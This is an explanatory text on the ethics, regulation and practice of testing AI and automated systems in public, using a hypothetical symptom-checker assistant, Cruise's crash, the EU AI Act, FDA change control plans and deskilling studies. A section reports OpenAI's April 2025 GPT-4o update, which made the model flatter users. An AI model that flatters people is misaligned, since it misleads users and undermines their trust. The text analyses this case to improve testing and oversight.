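In many drug trials, an independent monitoring board examines the results while the trial is running. Its members are usually doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the drug. They can compare how patients in each group are doing, which the company and the patients' doctors normally can't. The board recommends continuing the trial, changing it or stopping it.

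Independence matters because a company that has paid for a trial may explain away early signs of harm, or want to stop early after a run of good results. Stopping then tends to exaggerate the benefit and leaves less time for rare harms to appear. It also helps to keep interim results from the treating doctors, who might otherwise treat patients differently once one group seemed to be doing better.

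The symptom company could appoint an emergency doctor, a statistician and someone from a patients' group. Before the release, it would give them the stopping rules and agree in writing to pause whenever they recommend it. They should receive suspected misses within a day, with the full conversations and follow-up records, because summaries would contain only what the company chose to include.

### The crash report that left out the dragging

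A crash in San Francisco shows how much such a summary can omit. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. According to Cruise, the taxi couldn't avoid hitting her. The taxi stopped, then drove forward and dragged her about 20 feet.

The Cruise car's software had classified the impact as a collision with the car's side, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. It didn't detect that the pedestrian was underneath. Pulling over would normally be a cautious response to a minor collision, but here it added to her injuries. Cruise therefore needed to test what the car did after a crash as well as how well it avoided one.

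By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, describes what the company told NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Employees didn't mention the dragging when they spoke to the regulator, and technical problems prevented them from playing the part of the video that showed it. The written report that afternoon also left it out. Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day, but another report ten days after the crash didn't correct the omission. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video, which it had requested.

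California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. KQED reported that the state had found the cars unsafe and accused the company of misrepresenting safety data. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. About a month after the crash, it recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday.

Cruise's law firm concluded that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Cruise later admitted a criminal charge of giving the regulator a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, in addition to a $1.5 million penalty from the regulator. Cruise made the admission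 in a deal to avoid prosecution, so no court tested the evidence at trial, but the admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion.

Under its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise had to report how many cars it was running, how far they drove and whether anyone was in the driver's seat. It also had to report relevant software updates and traffic violations, and meet the regulator every three months. The symptom company's board should receive the equivalent information, starting with the first live consultation, including what the assistant did after each mistake. If the assistant tells someone to rest and that person writes ten minutes later that they can't breathe, the board needs to see both of the assistant's replies.

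## Permission and consent for tests in public

An independent board can tell the symptom company when to stop a test, but it can't accept a risk on someone else's behalf. Before the test starts, the company has to work out whose agreement it needs and what it owes to people it can't ask.

### Participants and bystanders

A *participant* knows about the test and can refuse to take part. People give *informed consent* when they agree freely, after learning what the test involves and what could go wrong. The symptom company should ask its users for consent when they sign up. If it asked when they typed "crushing chest pain", reading the form would delay the call for an ambulance. The company should also offer anyone who refuses another way to get advice, such as a nurse's phone line. Otherwise, some people may agree only because they have no other way to get it.

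Asking for consent can also change the results. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) points out that people who dislike experiments may be less likely to volunteer and more likely to drop out. The remaining participants may differ from the product's eventual users. The company should record how many people refuse and, where it can, how they differ from those who agree.

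Testers usually can't ask bystanders for consent as they would participants. The company behind the symptom assistant doesn't know in advance whose ambulance the assistant will delay. A driverless taxi passes thousands of people a day, and its operator has no practical way to ask each of them for consent.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) gives two further reasons why individual consent doesn't work for new technology. People can't be informed about risks that are still unknown. And if everyone affected had to agree, any one person could block a technology, however much it would help the rest. If a trial affects 10,000 residents and each independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is about 1 in 22,000.

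The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger had earlier proposed letting a group with similar interests consent on behalf of the people affected. Van de Poel objects that each member still has a veto if the group has to be unanimous, and that the outvoted members haven't consented if a majority is enough. He therefore accepts collective approval, but adds protections for people who might lose out.

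### Van de Poel's sixteen conditions

Van de Poel started from the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule, three codes for research on people. He sorted their requirements under four principles: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. He then adapted the requirements to technologies whose risks nobody fully knows yet.

The table applies the resulting conditions to two invented cases. In one, a company runs driverless taxis in a single city. In the other, a company makes its chatbot more agreeable for all users without telling them.

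| Condition | Driverless taxi trial | Unannounced chatbot change |
|---|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Met if the company has already used simulators and test tracks | Probably not met, because volunteers could try the new version first |
| Someone monitors the risks and protects privacy | Cameras help, but they also film people who never agreed | The company can read conversations, but these are private and may not reveal harm |
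| The company can and will change or stop the test | It can take the cars off the road | It can restore the old version |
| It contains the risks as far as reasonably possible | It can limit speeds, areas and hours | Not met if all users get the change at once |
| It expands in deliberate steps | It can add cars gradually | Not met |
| The test stays flexible and avoids locking people in | Easier before the city cuts bus routes | Harder once users grow attached to the new personality |
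| The test doesn't weaken people's ability to cope with surprises | Met while other transport remains | Doubtful if users stop seeking other opinions |
| It is reasonable to expect benefits for society | Safer or cheaper travel is plausible | More enjoyable conversations may not be a benefit |
| Responsibilities are clear | A permit can assign them | They may be clear only inside the company |
| The people affected are informed | Possible through signs and local news | Not met |
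| Democratically legitimate bodies approve | Met if a public authority issues a permit | Not met |
| The people affected can influence the test | Possible through public consultation | They can only complain afterwards |
| They can withdraw | Passengers can, but pedestrians can't | Users can leave, but only if they notice |
| Vulnerable people are excluded, get extra protection or benefit especially | Needs separate evidence for children and blind pedestrians | The company may not know which users are children or in distress |
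| Hazards and benefits are fairly shared | Doubtful if riders benefit while pedestrians bear the risk | Doubtful if most users enjoy it and a few come to harm |
| Harm is reversible or, failing that, compensated | Insurance can pay, but can't undo a death | Users may struggle to prove that the change harmed them |

The taxi trial puts people in greater physical danger than the chatbot test, but it can meet more of the conditions because a public authority can examine it beforehand and the company can expand it slowly. The chatbot case still matters, as OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows. Users who found the flattery strange could stop using the product, but those who enjoyed it had little reason to suspect a problem.

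Van de Poel considers each condition binding unless there is a stronger moral reason to set it aside. He doesn't want the conditions used as a checklist, because the number a test meets doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. For instance, a chatbot company might be justified in skipping notice in order to close a dangerous security hole, but not in order to make people spend longer talking to the product.

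The conditions also leave hard judgements open. Van de Poel doesn't require the expected benefits to outweigh the risks, because people may gain the knowledge needed for that calculation only from the experiment. This is reasonable when the risks are unknown. But if the symptom company already has an upper bound on missed emergencies, it should use that bound to weigh the risks against the benefits.

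### Releasing a change to everyone is also an experiment

A company that gives all its users an untested change knows no more about what will happen than a company that first tries the change on some of them. It will also find the effect harder to measure, because no users still have the old version for comparison. Meyer and colleagues argue that if two options are both acceptable and neither is known to be better, assigning people to them at random is no worse than imposing one on everybody.

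Pearson Education randomly assigned schools to three versions of its software. Two showed students encouraging messages and the third showed none. The company drew public criticism, although probably nobody would have complained if it had shown the messages to all students. Students who didn't see the messages attempted more problems.

A limited test can also reduce harm. Suppose the symptom company rewrites its emergency advice and unknowingly raises the number of people who stay at home from 1 to 3 per 1,000 emergencies. With 10,000 emergencies a year, 30 people would stay at home if everyone got the new wording, and 12 if a random tenth of users did, compared with 10 under the old wording. Such a small test could easily miss the difference, but it would limit the harm while it ran.

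People may still prefer a full release to a test. Across 16 studies with 5,873 participants, Meyer and colleagues asked each person to judge only one decision, which was either to adopt one policy, to adopt another, or to compare the two in a randomized test. When the policies concerned the design of driverless cars, 11.5% objected to adopting one policy, 19.0% to adopting the other, and 28.0% to the test.

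Lack of consent was one reason people disliked the tests. In four experiments where researchers analysed people's comments, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy applied to everyone made the same complaint, although nobody had been asked in that case either. Healthcare workers disliked the tests about as much as the public did.

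### Do people object to the test or to what it contains?

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, explain this more simply. People can object to an experiment because they object to one of its conditions, even if they don't dislike experiments. For example, if 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, then 60% will object to an experiment that serves one or the other at random.

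The driverless-car result fits this explanation well. If people's objections to the two policies are unrelated, 28.3% should object to at least one of them (1 − 0.885 × 0.81), which is almost exactly the share who objected to the test.

Dietvorst and colleagues reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios by comparing the test with the policy each person liked less. On a five-point scale, the test scored 3.48 and the less-liked policy 3.44, so the apparent dislike of experiments disappeared. But each original participant had rated only one option, so the reanalysis had to pair ratings from different people. It used a new sample of 99 people to estimate how closely one person's two ratings would agree.

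For *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (2020), Heck, Chabris and colleagues asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test lower than the policy they liked less. The exception was the driverless car scenario, where 42% of participants ranked the test as the best option and 31% ranked it as the worst. Even in that scenario, 16% objected to the test but to neither policy.

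Asking the same person about all three options answers the statistical criticism, but not a criticism of the wording. In one scenario, a hospital director tests whether badges or posters remind doctors to prevent infections. Dietvorst and colleagues think readers may object because the director seems to withhold an available safeguard from some patients.

*Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) questioned how widely the effect applies. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) replied that a direct repeat of the original study had succeeded. Six altered versions gave mixed results, but so many details had changed at once that nobody could tell which mattered. Some people clearly dislike randomized tests of acceptable options, but the evidence is too mixed to predict how a particular city or group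 of patients will react.

An inconsistency in people's attitudes doesn't show that companies should ask for less permission, because companies could instead ask for more before a full release. Meyer and colleagues themselves accept that people can reasonably demand consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them.

The argument also covers only comparisons between acceptable options. It might justify comparing two approved versions of a driverless taxi's software, but not putting the first driverless taxi on the street, because a pedestrian may reasonably object to having any there. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that comparing online messages usually carries little risk, but suggests using a platform the researcher controls when the topic is sensitive. Researchers can then ask for consent, or explain the test afterwards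 if telling people first would spoil it. The symptom company should ask for consent first because emergency advice is sensitive enough to require it.

### The European Union's rules

*Article 60* of the EU's AI Act regulates tests of high-risk AI outside the laboratory before a product goes on sale. It originally covered only the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as policing and migration control. In July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 extended it to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys. The symptom assistant would probably be covered even without this extension, because Annex III includes systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

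The same regulation added the EU AI Act's *Article 60a* for another group of products, which includes motor vehicles. EU countries can choose whether to allow tests under this article. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, Article 60 doesn't apply directly to these products. Instead, Article 60a carries over many of its conditions:

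| Requirement | Symptom assistant, under Article 60 | Driverless taxi, under Article 60a |
|---|---|---|
| Testing plan | The company submits it to the national authority that supervises products on the market | The company agrees it with the responsible national authority |
| Approval | The authority approves the test, or doesn't answer within 30 days in a country that treats silence as approval | The country first adopts a framework for such tests and notifies the European Commission |
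| Time limit | Six months, plus six more if the company notifies the authority and explains why | The same |
| Oversight | Qualified people with the training and authority to do the job | The same |
| Consent | Subjects give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without a reason | The same |
| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output | Not carried over |
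| Serious incidents | The company reports them and reduces the danger at once, or suspends or ends the test | The same |
| Damage | The company is liable under existing EU and national law | The same |

To obtain informed consent under Article 61, the company must explain the purpose and conditions of the test, how long the person will take part and any inconvenience involved. It must also explain how to refuse, withdraw or ask for a decision to be reversed. The company must date and document the consent and give the person a copy. Police tests are exempt if asking for consent would make them impossible, but they must not have any negative effect on the people involved.

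The time limit makes rare failures harder to measure. At 1,000 consultations a day, the symptom company would see about 1,800 emergencies in six months and 3,650 in a year. To reach the 2,995 it needs, it would have to get an extension and learn what nearly everyone with an emergency did. People who withdraw can also have their personal data deleted. The company should report how many people do this, because their missing outcomes could include missed emergencies.

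Article 60 requires that people can reverse the assistant's output, which protects them less than it may seem to. A user having a stroke can disregard advice to stay in bed, but if they follow it for two hours, they can't undo the delay in treatment. Van de Poel sets a stricter condition by asking whether the harm itself can be reversed. The company should apply his version by having a clinician check the advice before the delay becomes dangerous.

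Articles 60 and 61 have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The amendments that took effect on 27 July added Article 60a, but it permits a test only once a country has adopted a framework. The duties for released high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

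Article 60 doesn't protect users of a chatbot already on sale, because it covers only tests before release. It also covers only high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot usually isn't one. These articles therefore wouldn't require the company in the earlier example to ask for consent before changing its chatbot's personality for everyone.

### What "subject" leaves out

The Act defines a *subject* as a person who participates in the test. A passenger in a driverless taxi clearly participates. If a pedestrian who crosses in front of the taxi also counted, the company would need her informed consent, and a test on a public street would be practically impossible. Since Article 60a exists to make such tests possible, she probably isn't a subject.

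A pedestrian who does not count as a subject loses the rights to consent, to withdraw and to have her personal data deleted, although data-protection law may give her other rights. The requirement to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability also covers only subjects, so it protects a blind passenger but may not protect a blind pedestrian.

The Act still gives bystanders some protection. If the company's taxi kills a pedestrian, the company has to report it, because the death of any person counts as a serious incident. The company's liability isn't limited to damage suffered by subjects. A national framework under Article 60a also has to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. But reports and compensation come after the harm, and the framework may not give bystanders a say in the test.

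A company can do more than the Act requires. The company testing the symptom assistant could first ask the local ambulance service how many extra calls it can handle, and agree to pause the test if the assistant causes more than that. The service can't consent for each person waiting for an ambulance, but it knows what a delay would do to them and has no stake in the assistant's success. For a taxi trial, organizations for blind people and wheelchair users could help choose the tests and the streets.

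### Driverless-taxi permits in Britain and California

Permits let public bodies decide on behalf of people the company can't ask. Britain lets companies test automated cars with a safety driver under ordinary traffic law, without a special permit. A company can apply for a permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 to run or trial a driverless taxi service.

Government ministers grant these permits after consulting the emergency services and road authorities that the service would substantially affect. If the service resembles a taxi, ministers also need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. A permit lasts at most five years, and ministers can suspend or withdraw it. The holder must publish reports on the service, including how it protects passengers and meets the needs of older and disabled people.

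In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use. To carry paying passengers, a company also needs approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission. At the time of the Cruise crash, the state's rules gave companies ten days to report any crash that caused injury or damage. Companies with testing permits also had to report disengagements every year. The DMV could suspend a permit immediately to protect the public, as it did with Cruise. In 2025 it proposed changing what companies have to report.

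California and Britain give local authorities different powers. In August 2023, the California commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, despite objections from city officials. A British licensing authority could have blocked a similar service by refusing consent. Van de Poel's condition requires approval by democratically legitimate bodies, but it doesn't settle whose decision should count when a state and a city disagree. The city's residents encounter the cars every day, but the state is also accountable to people elsewhere who might benefit from the trial's results.

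## Testing again when the system or its users change

A British permit for a driverless taxi service can last five years, but the software, the streets and the passengers' habits may all change within months. The symptom company has the same problem because it tested one version of its assistant, mostly with people who had never used it before, and those test results become less reliable as the assistant or its users change.

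### How test results go out of date

Some changes affect what the assistant says, while others affect what people do with it:

| Change | Example | What the company can no longer assume |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | The company trains the model on recent conversations | The assistant gives the same advice as before, even on cases unrelated to the new data |
| New instructions | The company tells the model to sound warmer | The assistant still tells people when they are wrong |
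| New interface | The ambulance advice moves below a list of possible causes | People still read it |
| New users | An insurer offers the assistant to people over 75 | The tests included people like the current users |
| New habits | Regular users stop checking the advice with relatives | Someone else will catch a mistake |
| New surroundings | Waits for an ambulance double | People who get the right advice still act on it |

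The last three can happen without anyone at the company changing the software. If the assistant runs on another company's model, the first can also happen without the company choosing it.

### What earlier results can still support

The company doesn't always have to repeat the whole test after an update. Suppose the first version went through 2,995 emergencies without a miss, and the update changes only the advice about strokes, which make up 5% of emergencies. The company can keep its results for the other 95% if the assistant gives the same replies in those cases, the same mix of people uses it, and they respond as before. It then needs only about 150 new stroke cases without a miss to replace the old stroke results.

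Testing 150 cases with emergency cards would be manageable. Collecting that many in live use would take about 300,000 consultations, as many as the original test, because strokes are no more common than before.

The calculation is wrong if the update has effects that nobody noticed. Suppose the update also changed the advice about asthma attacks, which make up another 2% of emergencies. If one in five of those users stayed at home as a result, the assistant would miss 4 emergencies per 1,000 from asthma alone. When the company retrains the model, it usually can't identify any part that is unaffected.

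After an update, the old test results support the new version only as far as the company has reason to believe that the new version is no worse. If the company is 95% confident that the old version met the target and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, it can be at least 85% confident that the new one meets the target, because the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%. If it updates the system every month and is 98% confident each time that the new version is no worse, this minimum falls from 95% to 71% in a year, and the company needs new tests to raise it again.

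### Systems that learn during use

A system that changes only through updates gives testers a fixed version to examine, but one that learns during use may change before they finish their report, and each user may have a different version. The company therefore has to test how the system learns as well as what it has learned so far.

*Scenario-based Automatic Testing of a Machine Learning Solution* describes how to do this for OCE, a program that assembles small applications from the devices and services around a person and learns from that person's reactions. Each test first builds a history, then checks what OCE has learned from it. In one example, a user called Mary prefers to book a meeting room by voice. The voice service then disappears, so she books by text. When the voice service returns, the tester checks whether OCE offers it to her again.

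The tester specifies Mary's choices in advance, because no real person could work through thousands of such histories. The tester also runs each history several times and averages the results, because OCE is designed to sometimes try an option other than the one it predicts is best. With a real user, a bad result can be hard to interpret, because the program may have learned badly or may have learned correctly from someone who misunderstood the question.

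The symptom company could write a test history in which a mistake would be more dangerous. On three evenings, a user has harmless chest pain, gets advice to call an ambulance and rates the advice as unhelpful. On the fourth evening, the user has a heart attack. If the assistant has learned to reassure this person, it will fail the test, even though it would give a new user with the same symptoms the right advice. The company shouldn't rely on an average here, because an assistant that advises an ambulance in 19 of 20 runs scores 95% even though the one failure could kill someone.

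There are also far too many histories to test. If users can rate each of ten conversations as helpful or unhelpful, or leave it unrated, there are 59,049 possible histories before the eleventh conversation. The company therefore needs limits on what the assistant can learn:

- It can learn a user's preferred language and reading level, but it can't change the rules for recommending an ambulance.
- It can ask questions in a different order, but it can't drop the ones about breathing, chest pain and sudden weakness.
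- Before any learned change takes effect, it has to pass a set of emergency cases automatically.
- If monitoring stops working, learning stops too, and the company can restore the last tested version.

With these limits, the company can focus its tests on the changes that are still possible. It still needs to test those changes with people, because even a simpler vocabulary could make a warning sound less urgent.

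### A procedure for each update

For a system that stays frozen between updates, the company can follow the same steps each time:

1. It writes down everything that changed since the last tested version, including instructions, filters, screens and any model from a supplier.
2. It runs both versions on the same cases and has a clinician read every case where the advice differs.
3. It returns to its table of steps and mistakes, and marks each step that the update could affect.
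4. It tests those steps with new volunteers and with regular users. Regular users matter because they may look for the ambulance button where it used to be.
5. It runs a fixed set of older cases, including every serious failure it has ever found.
6. It compares the results with criteria it set beforehand, and doesn't release the update if the update fails them.
7. It releases the update in stages, as it did with the first version, and keeps the old version ready.

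The second step is a form of *differential testing*, in which testers look for faults by giving several versions of a program the same input. Suppose the two versions give different advice in 200 of 10,000 cases. A clinician could read all 200 in a few days. But the company should first run the old version twice on the same cases, because a language model's answers vary. If its two runs give different advice in 150 cases, much of the difference between versions may be chance. As Chandrasekaran and colleagues note, the method detects a fault only if at least one version produces a different output, so it won't find mistakes that are the same in both versions.

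The fixed set of cases loses value each time developers use it. Once they know which cases the last update failed, they can fix those and leave similar ones broken. The company should therefore keep some cases secret from the developers. It also needs to add new cases, because a set from three years ago won't include a new illness or a popular new medicine.

### Change control plans for medical devices

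In the United States, medical device manufacturers often need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets them get permission for certain updates in advance. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, which National Law Review dates to 18 August 2025. Like the December 2024 version, it recommends a plan with three parts. The first describes each planned change. The second, the *modification protocol*, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

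FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another application, as long as it follows the protocol. According to the 2024 version, the protocol should state that if an update fails its acceptance criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not make the change.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects nearly as many unstable patients as the original. One retrained version meets these criteria, so the manufacturer can release it. Another turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs new permission to advertise this, because the plan contains no method for testing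 predictions.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. Comparing only with the previous version could let performance decline slowly. If the symptom company accepted any update that raised the share of volunteers who stay at home by at most one percentage point, ten updates could raise it from 5% to 15%.

The plans can also cover software that updates itself. FDA says these plans are more complex but that it will consider them. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for automatic updates. It also recommends that manufacturers state whether every device will change in the same way or whether, for example, each hospital will end up with its own version.

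People play a smaller part in these plans than they should. One of many questions in an appendix is whether testing on stored data is enough or users need to try the device. The alarm example covers how often the alarm sounds and how many unstable patients it detects, but not how staff respond. Fewer false alarms could lead staff to trust the alarm more and check patients less often.

It is less clear how such plans would work for a chatbot. In August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that these devices can change when their prompts, safety filters, interface or model change, and that many rely on another company's model. FDA is considering whether manufacturers should also monitor that underlying model, according to National Law Review's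 *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper sets no policy, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions on which FDA wants comments.

### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

An update can pass its tests and still fail, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 did when it made the model more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of users' feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept flattery in check.

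Before release, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests with fixed sets of questions | Generally good |
| Live comparison with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with experienced staff | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time but hadn't told its hands-on testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that had scored well. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

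The live comparison couldn't settle the matter, because users may approve of an answer because it flatters them. The symptom company would make the same mistake if it judged its emergency advice by users' ratings, since most people would rather hear that they can stay in bed. It could instead ask volunteers to say "It's just indigestion, isn't it?" and count how often the assistant wrongly agrees.

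OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By 27 April, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. With that many users, a problem affecting 1 in 10,000 would reach about 50,000 people.

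OpenAI then announced several changes:

- It would add tests for flattery to those required before release.
- Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and the live comparison looked good.
- Some updates would go first to users who volunteered to try them and give feedback.
- Hands-on testing would carry more weight.
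- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but OpenAI published them as commitments within days of the withdrawal, so the account can't show whether they worked. The account also gives no figures for the tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how strong the favourable evidence was.

OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. A model that doesn't change between updates can therefore still treat a regular user differently from a new one. Changes in how people used ChatGPT were also part of the problem. The company wrote that many people now asked for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier.

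### Evidence that users change

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experienced professionals may get worse at working without AI once they are used to having it. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. Doctors then used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

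Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The study can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes at the time, because doctors weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI for three months. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left doctors with less time for each patient. Doctors also found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. If AI helps doctors find adenomas, as many trials have found, this suggests that something else also lowered detection, such as the workload or a different mix of patients. Only 19 doctors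 performed the examinations, so a few of them could have had a large effect on the result.

The study is a good reason to test for lost skill, but not to assume that AI caused the six-point loss. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare how the two groups perform without it.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) did use random assignment, though for a different question. In the study, 52 mostly junior software developers completed a task with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. Because the study was a single session, it measured failure to learn new skills rather than loss of existing ones. The result still matters for supervision, because someone who has always worked with AI may never learn enough to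 catch its mistakes.

People's relationship with a chatbot may also change with use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

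People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the study. Voice seemed to have some benefits over text, but these shrank among heavy users. Participants chose how long to talk, so the study can't show that heavy use made them lonelier. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it only compares different ways of using one. It lasted four weeks, which may be too short for some effects to appear.

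The symptom company could avoid both weaknesses by giving the assistant to a random half of its volunteers and making the other half wait three months. After the three months, it would give everyone emergency cards, first without the assistant, as if the service had failed, and then with it. If 10% of the people who had waited would stay at home without the assistant, compared with 15% of regular users, the company would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If regular users did worse without the assistant, an outage would be more dangerous a year after release than on the first day.

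### What to monitor after release

The company can't repeat every test each month, so it needs to decide in advance what would trigger one:

| Signal | Possible explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes its model | The assistant may give different advice | Run the update procedure before users get the new model |
| The share of users who get ambulance advice moves outside its usual range | The model has changed, or more users are seriously ill | Have clinicians review a random sample of conversations |
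| Use grows in a group that the tests barely covered | The old results may not apply | Test with people from that group |
| Regular users give shorter answers or leave before the advice appears | They have become less careful | Repeat the emergency cards with regular users |
| Nurses correct fewer replies | The assistant has improved, or the nurses check less carefully | Plant errors and measure how many they catch |
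| Someone misses an emergency | Any of the above | Pause and look for the cause |

Each signal needs a threshold. Suppose clinicians review 500 random conversations a week and normally find unsafe advice in 2%, or about ten. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in only about 3 weeks out of 1,000, so 20 would be a reasonable threshold. But if the true rate doubled to 4%, the count would reach 20 in only about half of all weeks. A smaller increase could continue unnoticed for months, so the company should also check the rate over longer periods.

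There is no settled list of signals that a system should be retested. Mondaq reports that in September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in actual use, and asked what should trigger a reassessment.

Complaints and incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody expected, but they are a poor measure of how often failures happen, because failures can go unreported. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone having a heart attack to stay at home, that person may die. A survivor may blame themselves or never learn that the advice was wrong, and the hospital may not know that they asked a chatbot first. Users who like a harmful answer have no reason to complain.

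Suppose the assistant handles a million consultations a year, including 10,000 emergencies, and misses 30 of those emergencies, when its target is fewer than ten. If half of the people affected or their families realize that the delay mattered, 40% of those connect it with the assistant, and a quarter of those report it, the company will receive one or two reports. It might conclude that the assistant is doing far better than its target. Reports could also triple after a newspaper article even if the assistant hasn't changed.

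FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). FDA's discussion paper also acknowledges that some users may not recognize a wrong answer, so this trade makes sense only if companies look for harm themselves instead of waiting for users to report it.

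Phoning random users would find few missed emergencies, because 1,000 calls would reach only about ten people who had an emergency. With users' consent, the company could instead search hospital and death records for users who had a heart attack, stroke or other emergency within two days of using the assistant. It could then read their conversations and ask the survivors what they did after getting the advice.
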